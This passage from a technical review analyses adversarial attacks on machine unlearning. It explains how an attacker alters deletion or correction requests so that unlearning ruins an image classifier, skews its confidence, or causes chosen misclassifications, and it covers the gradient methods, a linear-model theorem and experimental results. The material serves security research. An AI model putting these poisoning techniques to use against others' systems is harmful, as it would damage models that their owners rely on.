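If the owner takes $T$ steps, the images affect the result in two ways. They contribute to the gradient at every step that uses them, and each change they cause alters the parameters from which all later steps start.

The attacker runs the steps forwards, keeping the parameters $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, and then works backwards. Let $a_t$ be the gradient of the final retain loss with respect to $\theta_t$, so that $a_T = \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_T)$. If every step uses the full forget set, then

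$$a_t = a_{t+1} + \eta H_t \, a_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla g(X) = \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t^\top a_{t+1}$$

where $H_t$ and $M_t$ are the Hessian and the mixed derivatives of the forget loss at $\theta_t$. Only products with vectors appear here too. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses the same recursion to design harmful training records, with minus signs because training goes downhill.

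In the worked example with the input at 1.1, a second unlearning step takes $w$ from 1.055 to 1.143 and raises the retain loss from 0.0015 to 0.0103. The gradient with respect to $x$ rises to 0.233, about seven times the single-step value. The first step contributes 0.138 of this and the second 0.095. The first contributes more because the second step amplifies its effect.

The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward calculation, and a straightforward program takes a lot of memory because it stores them for all $T$ steps at once. A common remedy, called checkpointing, saves only the parameters and the optimiser's state at each step and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that step. Kemaev and colleagues further reduce the memory for the recomputed part by differentiating the inner gradient forwards instead of backwards. On language models, this saved about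 75% of that memory in most of the configurations they tried.

For very long runs, even the saved parameters become too much to store. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) handles thousands of training steps by saving a few states and rerunning training from them to recover the others. The number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

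Even with enough memory, an attacker may not get usable gradients. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradients through a standard training run were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation, because small changes in the set-up had erratic effects on the result. They got useful gradients by redesigning the training to respond more smoothly. Their poisoning attack then lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. An attacker cannot redesign the unlearning procedure of the model's owner, so a long unlearning run may be harder to attack this way than a short one. Huang and colleagues' single-step experiments don't test this.

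### Keeping the changes small

Nothing in the algorithm so far stops the images from drifting far from the originals. In a stealthier version, Huang and colleagues limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If $X_0$ is the original forget set and $\epsilon$ the limit, the attacker checks the distance after every attack step. When it exceeds $\epsilon$, the attacker pulls the images straight back to the boundary:

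$$X \leftarrow X_0 + \epsilon \, \frac{X - X_0}{\lVert X - X_0 \rVert}$$

This operation is a projection onto a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original images. In the worked example, a limit of 0.1 around the starting input of 1.1 would bring 1.265 back to 1.2. Unlearning the record at 1.2 gives a retain loss of 0.0072, about half the damage of the unrestricted step.

Projecting after every step works better than running an unrestricted search and shrinking the result at the end, because an image with thousands of pixels can still move along the boundary after reaching it, and later steps can find more harmful changes of the permitted size. The distance measure also affects which changes are allowed. Qian and colleagues' limit of 8 brightness levels applies to each pixel separately, whereas a limit on the total change lets the attacker alter a few pixels heavily if the rest stay almost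 the same.

### The contrast with meta-learning

Huang and colleagues took the idea of differentiating through an update from meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. It looks for starting parameters from which one or a few training steps on a new task give good results. With one step of size $\alpha$, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$, and the gradient of the final loss with respect to the starting parameters is

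$$(I - \alpha H)\, \nabla L(\theta')$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ the Hessian. In MAML, the data stay fixed while the search changes the parameters to make the final loss small. In the attack, the parameters stay fixed while the search changes the data to make the final loss large.

This swap makes the second derivatives necessary. Finn and colleagues tried leaving out the $H$ term, which sped up the computation by roughly a third. When the task was to distinguish five unfamiliar kinds of object from one example of each, accuracy was 48.1% without the term and 48.7% with it. With five examples of each, accuracy was practically equal. The shortcut works because the starting parameters also feed directly into the new ones, and the identity matrix captures that direct route. Images have no such route, so the gradient in $X$ would be zero if the attacker dropped the second derivatives.

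Finn and colleagues suggest that the shortcut loses so little accuracy partly because common networks are almost linear over short distances, so many of their second derivatives are close to zero. This near-linearity need not weaken the attack. In the worked example, the prediction $wx$ is linear in both the parameter and the input, yet the mixed derivative is 1.2, because the input determines how strongly the parameter affects the prediction.

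### Which unlearning methods allow this

Grefenstette and colleagues show that gradients can pass through an update procedure if three conditions hold. In this attack, the retain loss must be differentiable in the final parameters, each update must be differentiable in the current parameters and the gradient it uses, and that gradient must be differentiable in the images. Gradient ascent on an ordinary image classifier meets all three conditions, at least almost everywhere.

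The same method works for the second-order update, which uses $H^{-1}$ in place of $\eta$. The attacker's gradient becomes $M^\top H^{-1} v$, provided the owner computes $H$ from stored data and not from the request. The attacker can avoid inverting $H$ by solving $Hu = v$ for $u$, using only repeated Hessian-vector products, and then computing the gradient as $M^\top u$. The uncertainty attack in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* also relies on closed-form updates, which give the new parameters by a formula instead of a series of steps.

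With SISA, the owner uses the request only to look up the stored record, so the attacker has no gradient to follow, no matter how the submitted pixels are changed. The same is true of any owner who unlearns its own copies of the data.

Text poses a different difficulty, because an attacker can replace a token but cannot change it by a small amount. Choosing which genuine records to delete has the same problem, since each record is either selected or not. Chen and colleagues list this non-differentiable selection among the main difficulties in attacking reasoning models. A general workaround is to give each record an adjustable weight and differentiate with respect to the weights, as Engstrom and colleagues do when choosing training data.

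Huang and colleagues leave non-differentiable methods to future research and give task vectors as an example. With this method, the owner trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting parameter change from the target model. Calling it non-differentiable may be too strong. If the extra training consists of ordinary gradient steps, an attacker could in principle differentiate through them, though a longer run would require more memory and be less reliable.

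### How long the search takes

The white-box attack takes little computing time. Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 attack steps on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and averaged five runs for each forget-set size. On CIFAR-10, the attack took about 72 seconds whether the forget set had 10 images or 100. On the larger ImageNet photographs, it took about 800 seconds for the smallest sets and about 1,760 seconds (just under half an hour) for 100 images.

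Each CIFAR-10 step therefore took about 0.07 seconds, which seems too short for a pass over nearly 50,000 retained images. The attacker probably estimated the retain loss from a sample of them. If so, the attack needs less of the retain set than the formula for $g$ implies.

These times are for one run with one choice of settings. Huang and colleagues report the largest damage they found over a grid of settings, with attack step sizes up to 5 and up to 5,000 steps. At the measured speed, 5,000 steps would take about six minutes on CIFAR-10 and nearly two and a half hours on ImageNet with 100 images, and the attacker would repeat the run for each step size.

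Larger forget sets generally needed larger attack steps and more of them, because the owner averages the forget loss over the images. In a set of 100, each image contributes a hundredth of the average, so its share of $M$ shrinks in proportion, and the same attack step size changes the image much less than in a set of 10.

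## Why small changes can be enough: a proof for linear models

Huang and colleagues partly explain why the harmful requests found by the search exist so close to honest ones, with a theorem about a classifier simple enough to analyse by hand. If an attacker slightly alters enough of the records in a deletion request, unlearning those records makes the classifier misclassify every record that stays in the training data.

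### The data, the classifier and the unlearning rule

Each of the $n$ training records is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The label is the sign of the inner product $\langle h^*, x\rangle$ (the sum of the products of matching entries), where $h^*$ is a hidden vector.

When $d$ is large, every record has a length close to 1, and any two records are almost at right angles. With a million features, the inner product of two records is typically about 0.001.

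The learning algorithm multiplies each record by its label and adds up the results:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier then predicts the sign of $\langle h, x\rangle$ for a record $x$. Its margin on a record is $y\langle h, x\rangle$, which is positive when the prediction is right. For a training record,

$$y_i\langle h, x_i\rangle = \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} y_i y_j\langle x_i, x_j\rangle \approx 1$$

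The 1 comes from the record's own contribution to $h$, and the other records add almost nothing because they are nearly orthogonal to that record. The classifier therefore classifies all its training data correctly.

To unlearn a forget set, the owner subtracts what its records contributed:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{forget}}} y\,x$$

This is also one step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1, if the loss on a record is $-y\langle h,x\rangle$ and the owner sums it over the forget set. When the request is honest, the result is the sum over the retain set, which is exactly what retraining would give. The damage in the theorem therefore comes entirely from the difference between the records in the request and those in the training data, not from a poor unlearning method.

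Few learning algorithms allow such a simple exact method. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies unlearning methods that use only the trained model and the forget set. It proves that, for several standard learners, two datasets can produce the same model, but retraining without the same records can give very different models. One such learner is the hard-margin support vector machine, which picks the boundary that separates the classes by the widest gap. For these learners, no useful method of this kind can stay within a fixed bound of retraining for every dataset and request.

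Ridge regression, which fits coefficients with a penalty on large values, has a similar problem. Suppose it fits one coefficient to a group of records, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. The coefficient is zero whatever the size of the group. With a penalty of 1, deleting a $+1$ record should change the coefficient to $-1/2$ if the group had two records, but only to $-1/6$ if it had six. The correct change therefore can't be determined from the fitted coefficient alone. The summing classifier avoids this problem because each record's contribution is separate from the others.

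### How the attack reverses the classifier

The attacker takes $m$ genuine records and shifts each by a distance $\varepsilon$ along the classifier's own direction, towards the side that matches its label:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, y\, \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Since $y^2 = 1$, the altered record's contribution is $yx' = yx + \varepsilon h/\lVert h\rVert$. The label cancels out of the second term, so all $m$ shifts push the classifier the same way. Write $h_F$ for the sum of the original forget records' contributions and $h_R = h - h_F$ for the retrained classifier. Unlearning the altered records gives

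$$h_{\text{new}} = h_R - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\lVert h\rVert}\, h$$

An unaltered request would produce $h_R$. The altered request also subtracts a multiple of the original classifier, which reverses the predictions if the multiple is large enough.

For a retained record, both $h_R$ and $h$ give a margin of about 1, so its new margin is about $1 - \varepsilon m/\lVert h\rVert$. The $n$ contributions in $h$ are nearly orthogonal and have length 1, so $\lVert h\rVert$ is only about $\sqrt n$. The attack therefore needs a little more than $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$ altered records. The theorem's formal version is that for some $m$ of order $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\beta$, three things hold together:

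- the trained classifier is right on all the training data
- unlearning the genuine records gives exactly the retrained classifier
- some change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each record in a random forget set makes the unlearned classifier wrong on the whole retain set.

The attack works because the shifts point in the same direction, while the records' genuine contributions point in different directions. Huang and colleagues describe it as a coordinated attack on a classifier built from diverse records. The attacker needs only the classifier $h$ and the forget set, not the retain set, because the attacker can determine the harmful direction from $h$.

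### An example with 10,000 records

Let $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The classifier's norm is about 100, and each altered record subtracts an extra 0.1 along its direction, so the margin on a retained record is about

$$1 - \frac{0.1\,m}{100} = 1 - \frac{m}{1000}$$

It turns negative above roughly 1,000 altered records, a tenth of the training set. The table also gives the margin on the original versions of the forgotten records.

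| Request | Margin on a retained record | Margin on a forgotten record |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 genuine records | 1 | 0 |
| 10 altered records | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 500 altered records | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 altered records | 0 | −1 |
| 2,000 altered records | −1 | −2 |

These values leave out the small random contributions from other records. After the honest request, the classifier retains no information about the forgotten records, so their margin is near zero. The altered requests push the margin below zero, so the classifier tends to misclassify those records.

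The larger the training set, the smaller the share of it the attacker needs to alter. With a million records, the norm is 1,000 and the attacker needs to alter about 10,000 records, or 1%. If the changes are too small, the training set doesn't contain enough records for the attack. With $n = 10{,}000$, a shift of 0.01 would require altering all of them.

A shift of 0.1 is small compared with the record's length of 1, but the owner could still detect it by running the classifier on the requested records before unlearning them. The classifier's margin is about 1 on a genuine record and $1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 11$ on an altered one. The attack makes each record an exaggerated example of its class, so that subtracting it removes more from the classifier than the original record added.

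### A gap in the printed proof

The printed proof of the theorem says that with enough altered records, $h_{\text{new}}$ equals $c\,h$ for some negative $c$. A negative multiple of $h$ would get every training record wrong, which would finish the argument. But the formula just before this line gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\lVert h\rVert}\Big) h - h_F$$

The step to $c\,h$ drops $h_F$, which isn't negligible. In the example, $h_{\text{new}}$ is about 18 degrees from $-h$ with 2,000 altered records and about 56 degrees from it with 1,100.

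The conclusion still holds. The missing term changes the margin on a retained record $x$ by $-y\langle h_F, x\rangle$, a sum of inner products between $x$ and the forget records. These inner products are all close to zero because the records are nearly orthogonal, so when $d$ is large enough, the sum is too small to make the margin positive again. The attacker may need a somewhat larger $m$ to offset this term, but $m$ is still of order $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$. The model also misclassifies the original forget records, with a margin of about $-\varepsilon m/\lVert h\rVert$.

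A small change to the attack would avoid the problem altogether. The attacker knows $h$ and the forget set, and can therefore compute $h_R = h - h_F$. Shifting the records along $h_R$ instead of $h$ gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon m}{\lVert h_R\rVert}\Big) h_R$$

This is an exact multiple of the retrained classifier. Once the factor is negative, it misclassifies every retained record that the retrained classifier would get right. In the example, this takes about 950 records instead of 1,000.

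### How many features the theorem needs

The theorem requires $n < \sqrt{d/\log(d/\beta)}$, where $n$ is the number of records, $d$ is the number of features and $\beta$ is the failure probability. The number of features must therefore grow slightly faster than the square of the number of records. For 10,000 records and a failure probability of 1%, $d$ must be at least 2.6 billion. The inequalities in the proof require about 12 billion, because they include a constant factor that the stated condition leaves out. Both figures are far larger than the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

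These figures are much higher than the attack needs. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the inner products with all the other records reduce a record's margin at once, but most of them cancel. With a million features, the other 9,999 records typically change a margin by only about 0.1. With that many features, the classifier should still fit all its training data, and 2,000 altered records should still reverse it.

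### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover new data, and Huang and colleagues point out that good performance there is impossible when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. The classifier has memorised its training records and learned almost nothing about the hidden rule. With 10,000 records and 2.6 billion features, it would be right on about 50.05% of new records, so even before the attack it is useful only for recognising its training data.

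The same learning algorithm does generalise when records greatly outnumber features, and the algebra of the attack still applies. With 50,000 records and 3,072 features, the dimensions of CIFAR-10, but still Gaussian data, the classifier would be right on about 90% of new records. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, altering about 6,500 records, or 13% of the training set, would reduce accuracy to chance, and altering more would push it lower. This share no longer shrinks as the training set grows, because the genuine contributions now align too and $\lVert h\rVert$ grows in proportion to $n$.

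Near-orthogonality also describes photographs poorly, since pictures of the same kind of object resemble each other. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form of logistic regression, another linear classifier, on correlated records. The owner uses gradient ascent with a retain-loss term, averaging each loss over its set and adding a penalty on large coefficients. In the simplest case, there is one coefficient and every record has the same loss. Retraining would leave the coefficient unchanged, but in the unlearning objective the two averages cancel, so only the penalty remains and the minimum is at zero. An honest request, with no altered records, can therefore erase what the classifier learned. The theorem rules this out by assuming near-orthogonal records, so it separates the effect of altering records from the harm that unlearning can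 do by itself.

The choice of loss also matters. With the usual logistic loss, a record's gradient shrinks as its margin grows, from about 0.27 times the record's length at a margin of 1 to about 0.000017 times at a margin of 11. If the owner used one step of gradient ascent on that loss, the altered records would contribute almost nothing to the update after the theorem's shift, and the attacker would have to find a different change.

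The theorem and the experiments differ most in the size of the request. Ten altered photographs can be enough to ruin an image classifier, while in the linear example ten altered records lower the margin only from 1 to 0.99. If the owner averaged over the forget set, as in the experiments, the linear attack would also lose its main advantage, because the total push would be the learning rate times $\varepsilon$ no matter how many records the attacker altered.

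### The conjecture about neural networks

Huang and colleagues suspect that neural networks are vulnerable for another reason, which is that a small change to an image's pixels can cause a larger change in its gradient. The theorem provides no evidence for this conjecture, because in the linear model a shift of 0.1 changes a record's contribution by exactly 0.1. Ten records could reverse the example classifier only if each shift changed its record's contribution by about 10, a hundred times as much.

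Such amplification is plausible. A trained network usually fits its training images well, so their gradients are small. But faint noise can make a network confidently misclassify an image, as evasion attacks show, and the gradient of the usual loss is then typically much larger.

Some indirect evidence suggests that small pixel changes can at least change the gradient's direction. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) examines "unlearnable" images, which are altered slightly so that a network trained on them learns little of use. It compares the gradients of clean and altered batches of CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-18, using eight methods of altering the images. Before training, the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was between 0.62 and 0.73. After ten passes through the altered data, it was between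 −0.09 and 0.01 for all eight methods.

This doesn't settle the conjecture, because cosine similarity measures the gradient's direction, not its size, and because the networks had trained on the altered images, whereas a target model has trained on the genuine ones. The effect also depends heavily on the parameters. After the first pass, the similarity was at least 0.99 for five of the eight methods, so the changes had barely affected the gradient's direction. A more direct test would take a network trained only on genuine images and compare the size of the gradients for those images before and after the attacker alters them.

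## What the attacks did to image classifiers

In the linear model, an attacker had to alter about 1,000 of 10,000 training records to reverse the classifier. Attacks on neural networks required far fewer altered records. Huang and colleagues ruined a classifier trained on about 50,000 photographs by having its owner make it unlearn ten altered ones.

### General failure after one update

Huang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from the unlearning competition and a ResNeXt-50, a larger network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each request size, they drew five random sets of training images. Starting from the same target model each time, they unlearned each set once in its original form and once after the attack had altered it. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two resulting models, in percentage points, so it excludes any accuracy lost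 by unlearning the original images.

| Data | Images unlearned | Retain set, mean drop | Retain set, largest drop | Test set, mean drop | Test set, largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 32.0 | 70.6 | 34.6 | 78.4 |
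| ImageNet | 20 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 69.3 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 88.3 | 88.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ten images did almost as much damage as a hundred. After the worst requests, the model correctly classified about 4% of the retain set and 3.6% of the test photographs, compared with about 99% of the retain set after an honest request. A model that guessed, or gave every photograph the same label, would get 10%, so the attack did more than erase what the classifier had learned. It moved most photographs to wrong labels, much as the theorem's attack reverses the linear classifier. The search rewards going that far because the loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

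ImageNet was harder to attack with very few images. With ten, the mean drop in accuracy was 32 points. One of the five sets caused a 71-point drop, but the other four averaged about 22. The mean drop rose to 80 points with 20 images and 97 points with 100, and at 100 all five sets gave nearly the same result. Huang and colleagues think the unlearning method is more sensitive when the forget set is small, and note that an attacker could try several sizes.

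The search may also have failed on some of the small sets. When the owner used the KL-divergence term, the most damaging of five ten-image requests lowered the ImageNet model's accuracy by 95 points. A single step with that term is in principle the same as one step of plain gradient ascent, so the gap between 71 and 95 points probably comes from which images were in the sets and how well the search went.

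Every request in the table was small enough for a single update, which moved the parameters by the average gradient of the forget set times a learning rate of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 or 0.05 on ImageNet. The altered images must have had a much larger gradient than the originals, or one that pointed in a much worse direction, for one step to do so much more damage than an honest request. This fits Huang and colleagues' conjecture that small pixel changes can greatly change a gradient. These runs did not limit the size of the changes, but the altered photographs printed in the paper look almost the same as the originals.

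The two variants of gradient ascent meant to protect the retain set did not help. Across both variants and all four request sizes, the largest drops were between 89 and 94 points on CIFAR-10 and between 94 and 97 on ImageNet. But these experiments took only one unlearning step, and the protective terms have almost no effect on that step. The KL-divergence term does not affect it, and the gradient of the retain loss is small because training has already lowered that loss. Both terms would start to counteract the damage at the second step, so an owner who unlearns over several steps with a retain-loss term might be better protected than the models tested here.

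For each forget set, Huang and colleagues also kept only the largest drop from their grid of attack settings, so even the means are averages of best results. This selection would exaggerate the effect in many experiments, but here an attacker can make the same selection by unlearning each candidate on a private copy of the model and submitting only the most damaging one. This works as long as the copy and the unlearning settings match the owner's. Attackers without the parameters generally did less damage.

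Huang and colleagues tested the single-class attack on CIFAR-10 and counted only results in which accuracy on the other nine classes fell by less than ten points. Accuracy on the targeted class still dropped substantially, whichever class they chose. The limit is fairly generous, though, because an owner might well notice a drop of nearly ten points on the other classes if the model normally classifies 99% of its training photographs correctly.

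An owner who tested the updated model before releasing it would notice a fall to 4% and could restore the old parameters. To do lasting damage, the attacker needs to cause a less obvious failure.

### Errors that the attacker chooses

In Qian and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wants the classifier to label particular birds as dogs. The attacker submits "corrected" training images that keep their original labels and differ from the originals by at most 8 brightness levels at every pixel.

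To make the model classify a bird photograph as a dog, the corrected images must together change the parameters roughly as training on that photograph with the label "dog" would. Their average gradient must therefore resemble that of the mislabelled photograph. The attacker adjusts the corrections to reduce the model's highest score for any other label minus its score for "dog". Once this gap falls below zero, the model classifies the photograph as a dog. In three trials on one group of training images, the gap shrank quickly over the first 15 rounds of the search and then levelled off around zero.

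In one experiment, Qian and colleagues attacked SISA, the exact method that retrains only the affected parts. They divided 40% of CIFAR-10's training images into five shards and trained a small network on each. The five networks vote, so the attacker needs to control three of them for a majority. The table gives the attack success rate when the attacker corrected images in three shards, and the attacked model's test accuracy. It also gives results for two approximate methods on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish.

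| Images replaced | SISA, success (%) | SISA, test accuracy (%) | First-order, success (%) | First-order, test accuracy (%) | Unrolling SGD, success (%) | Unrolling SGD, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52.5 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 88.6 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| 6% | 75.0 | 62.4 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 88.7 |
| 8% | 87.5 | 62.4 | 97.5 | 77.2 | 97.5 | 76.9 |
| 10% | 97.5 | 61.2 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 100.0 | 74.9 |

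With corrections in all five shards, the attack on SISA succeeded in 72% of attempts at 4% of the images and in every attempt at 8%. Random noise within the same pixel limit did poorly. The table's margins of error imply 40 attempts for each rate, so 97.5% means 39 successes.

These attacks were less discreet than their purpose suggests. On Dogfish, raising the share of replaced images from 6% to 8% brought the success rate close to 100%, but it also lowered the model's test accuracy by about 11 points. The SISA model classified only 61% to 63% of test photographs correctly after the attack, compared with 71% to 74% once Qian and colleagues had applied their defence, which suggests that the attack lowered general accuracy by about ten points. The attacker was therefore working against a fairly weak classifier, which may be easier to fool about a particular bird.

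The attacks also targeted a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 through three approximate unlearning methods. With 6% of the training images replaced, the attack succeeded in about 76% of attempts with the first-order update, 79% with unrolling SGD and 87% with amnesiac unlearning. Random noise had almost no effect with the first two methods, so the damage depended on choosing the changes carefully.

With amnesiac unlearning, however, random noise succeeded in 36.5% of attempts when the attacker used 10% of the images. This may be because the method undoes whole training batches, which held 128 images each in this experiment. If the attacker picks 2% of the images at random, about 92% of batches contain at least one of them, and at 10% practically all do. An owner who followed the method literally would undo almost the whole training run, then rely on the brief retraining that follows to restore the model.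 In the process, the model could start classifying some birds as dogs even though the noise wasn't designed to cause that.

Qian and colleagues also prove an upper bound, for the second-order update, on how far the gradient of the loss on the corrected data, taken at the new parameters, can be from the original gradient. The bound grows with the square of the permitted pixel change and the square of the number of corrected images, so doubling both raises it sixteenfold. They conclude that larger changes make the model less robust. This is plausible, but an upper bound doesn't prove it, because the actual difference could stay well below the bound.

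A request prepared for one set of photographs may also be of little use for another. In *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticise existing attacks for fixing their targets in advance, handling multiple attack requests inefficiently and becoming unstable because the loss is not convex.

### A correction is not quite a deletion

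Altered pixels in a deletion request have no effect on SISA, but altered pixels in a correction can, because the owner puts the new image into the shard and retrains on it. In the SISA result, Qian and colleagues' attacker is therefore poisoning the training data through the unlearning system.

Better unlearning would not prevent this. Suppose someone asks the owner of the one-parameter model to replace the 9 with 30, and the owner retrains from scratch on 2, 4 and 30. This gives $\theta = 12$, which is exactly what the request calls for. The owner has removed the old record perfectly, and the harm comes from the new one. The attack's success against SISA is therefore evidence that corrections are dangerous, but it doesn't show that exact deletion is dangerous.

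The same is true of the first-order update. In these experiments, the original images were genuine and chosen at random, and the attacker optimised only the corrected versions. The forget set itself was harmless. In Huang and colleagues' attack, by contrast, the altered images affect the model only through the unlearning step.

The GDPR also treats corrections and deletions separately. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, while Article 17 covers erasure. An owner who accepted deletions but no replacement images would be safe from this attack, though the law might not always allow the owner to refuse a correction. Qian and colleagues write that their attack extends easily to deleting whole records, but all the results above come from corrections.

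### Changing the confidence and keeping the label

A deletion request can also do harm without changing the labels a classifier predicts. A classifier usually gives a probability with each label, and people may use it to decide which cases to double-check. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, which shares several authors with the bird experiments, describes an attack on these probabilities. The attacker chooses genuine training records to delete so that the updated model is overconfident or underconfident on particular test images.

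For the unsure version, the attacker tries to shrink the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely labels. The attack loss reaches zero when the two are tied, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing further and changing the predicted label. A second term makes the result look natural. The researchers noticed that a model is more often underconfident about images with many close neighbours in the data and overconfident about unusual ones, so the attacker tries to give each target image probabilities similar to those of images with many close neighbours and the same predicted label.

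The attacker chooses the deletions by giving each available record an adjustable weight and searching for weights that align the owner's update with the parameter change that would most help the attack. The attacker runs this search several times from random starting weights and keeps the best result. In the experiments, the available records were the nearest neighbours of the target images.

The researchers measured the harm with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. An error of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. The table compares random deletions with a combined attack that makes some predictions too confident and others not confident enough. The model was a ResNet-18, and its owner used first-order unlearning.

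| Source of the probabilities | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, attack | ImageNet-100, random | ImageNet-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 0.100 | 0.338 | 0.209 | 0.431 | 0.191 | 0.353 |
| Average of several models | 0.115 | 0.287 | 0.207 | 0.391 | 0.151 | 0.255 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.206 | 0.293 | 0.199 | 0.347 |
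| Isotonic regression | 0.097 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.282 | 0.143 | 0.190 |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression adjust a trained model's probabilities to match its actual accuracy. Isotonic regression limited the damage best, but the error on CIFAR-10 still doubled. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the attack did not cause all of the increase, since random deletions alone raised the error of the model's unadjusted output from 0.139 to 0.191.

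The attacker targets chosen test images, so these errors presumably apply to those images and not to the classifier's predictions in general. An owner who checks only overall accuracy might therefore miss the attack. On images whose labels stayed the same, the researchers' attack raised the calibration error far more than the kind of attack that changes labels.

A deletion request can also make a model easier to fool with later evasion attacks. *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* describes requests that do this by removing a small fraction of the training data. The effect is greatest for models that were trained to resist evasion attacks.

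### How much damage gradient ascent does by itself

Much of the damage attributed to an attacker may be damage that the unlearning method would do anyway. Jasiorski and colleagues report that they could significantly degrade classifiers without any advanced attack. Huang and colleagues account for this by subtracting the harm an honest request does from the harm the attack does. But they had tuned the learning rate to make honest requests work well, so the harm they subtract comes from a favourable case.

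Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that such settings can be hard to find. Without any attack, they used gradient ascent to unlearn sets of CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-9, a smaller relative of ResNet-18. For each combination of settings, they produced 100 unlearned models and compared them with 100 retrained ones. For every image, they measured how much the two groups differed in how strongly they favoured the correct label. Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. Alternating ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set was not reliable either.

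The results depended heavily on the choice of images to unlearn. No run succeeded on a set of images with an especially strong influence on the model's predictions. On random images, some gradient ascent runs brought the model's behavior on the forget set closer to that of a retrained model, but clearly damaged its performance on other images. On a third set, the alternating method sometimes worked, removing 0.2% of the data with about a quarter of the computation needed for full retraining.

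With only ten random images to forget, a few runs of gradient ascent seemed to unlearn them without breaking the model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because they could recognise the good runs only by comparing them with retrained models, and an owner who has those doesn't need gradient ascent. An attacker can measure damage on a private copy without a retrained model, and so can use the same search over settings to find a request that damages the model.

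It is hard for the owner to know when to stop unlearning. Georgiev, Park and colleagues explain that each record to be forgotten has its own target, the loss it would have under a retrained model. The owner doesn't know these targets, and different records reach them at different times. Stopping early leaves some records not fully forgotten, while continuing raises the loss on others above their targets.

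For a random forget set, the owner at least knows the average to aim for, because a retrained model should do about as well on the forgotten images as on new ones. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues put this into a bound. If the forget set $F$ contains $|F|$ random records, then the accuracy of the retrained model on them and its accuracy on new data satisfy

$$P\big(|\text{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \text{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

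With 1,000 records in the forget set, the chance that its accuracy differs from test accuracy by five points or more is at most about 1.3%. Driving forget-set accuracy well below test accuracy is therefore a mistake, even though gradient ascent keeps lowering it. With ten records, as in Huang and colleagues' smallest attacks, the bound for a five-point difference is greater than 1 and uninformative, so the owner has little idea what accuracy to expect.

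The retain-loss term can make things worse when the forgotten records resemble retained ones. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give an example with 14 records on a line:

- five negative records at −1
- four positive records at 1
- one negative record at 3
- four positive records at 4.

Their small classifier can get all the records right except the one at 3. Someone then makes an honest request to delete two of the four positive records at 4. Retraining would keep the same boundary and get 11 of the 12 remaining records right. But in the unlearning objective, the two deleted records cancel out the two remaining ones, so the group at 4 no longer affects the boundary. The boundary shifts so that the record at 3 is classified correctly but the two records left at 4 are not, which lowers the score to 10 out of 12. More training on the retain set may not repair this, because the model is now in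 a different local minimum.

Stopping early doesn't always help. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that for logistic regression with one coefficient, where every record pulls the coefficient the same way, the retrained value and the minimum of the unlearning objective never lie on the same side of the original value. Even the first step moves away from the retrained model or, at best, gets no closer to it. They acknowledge that their proofs cover only simple models and methods.

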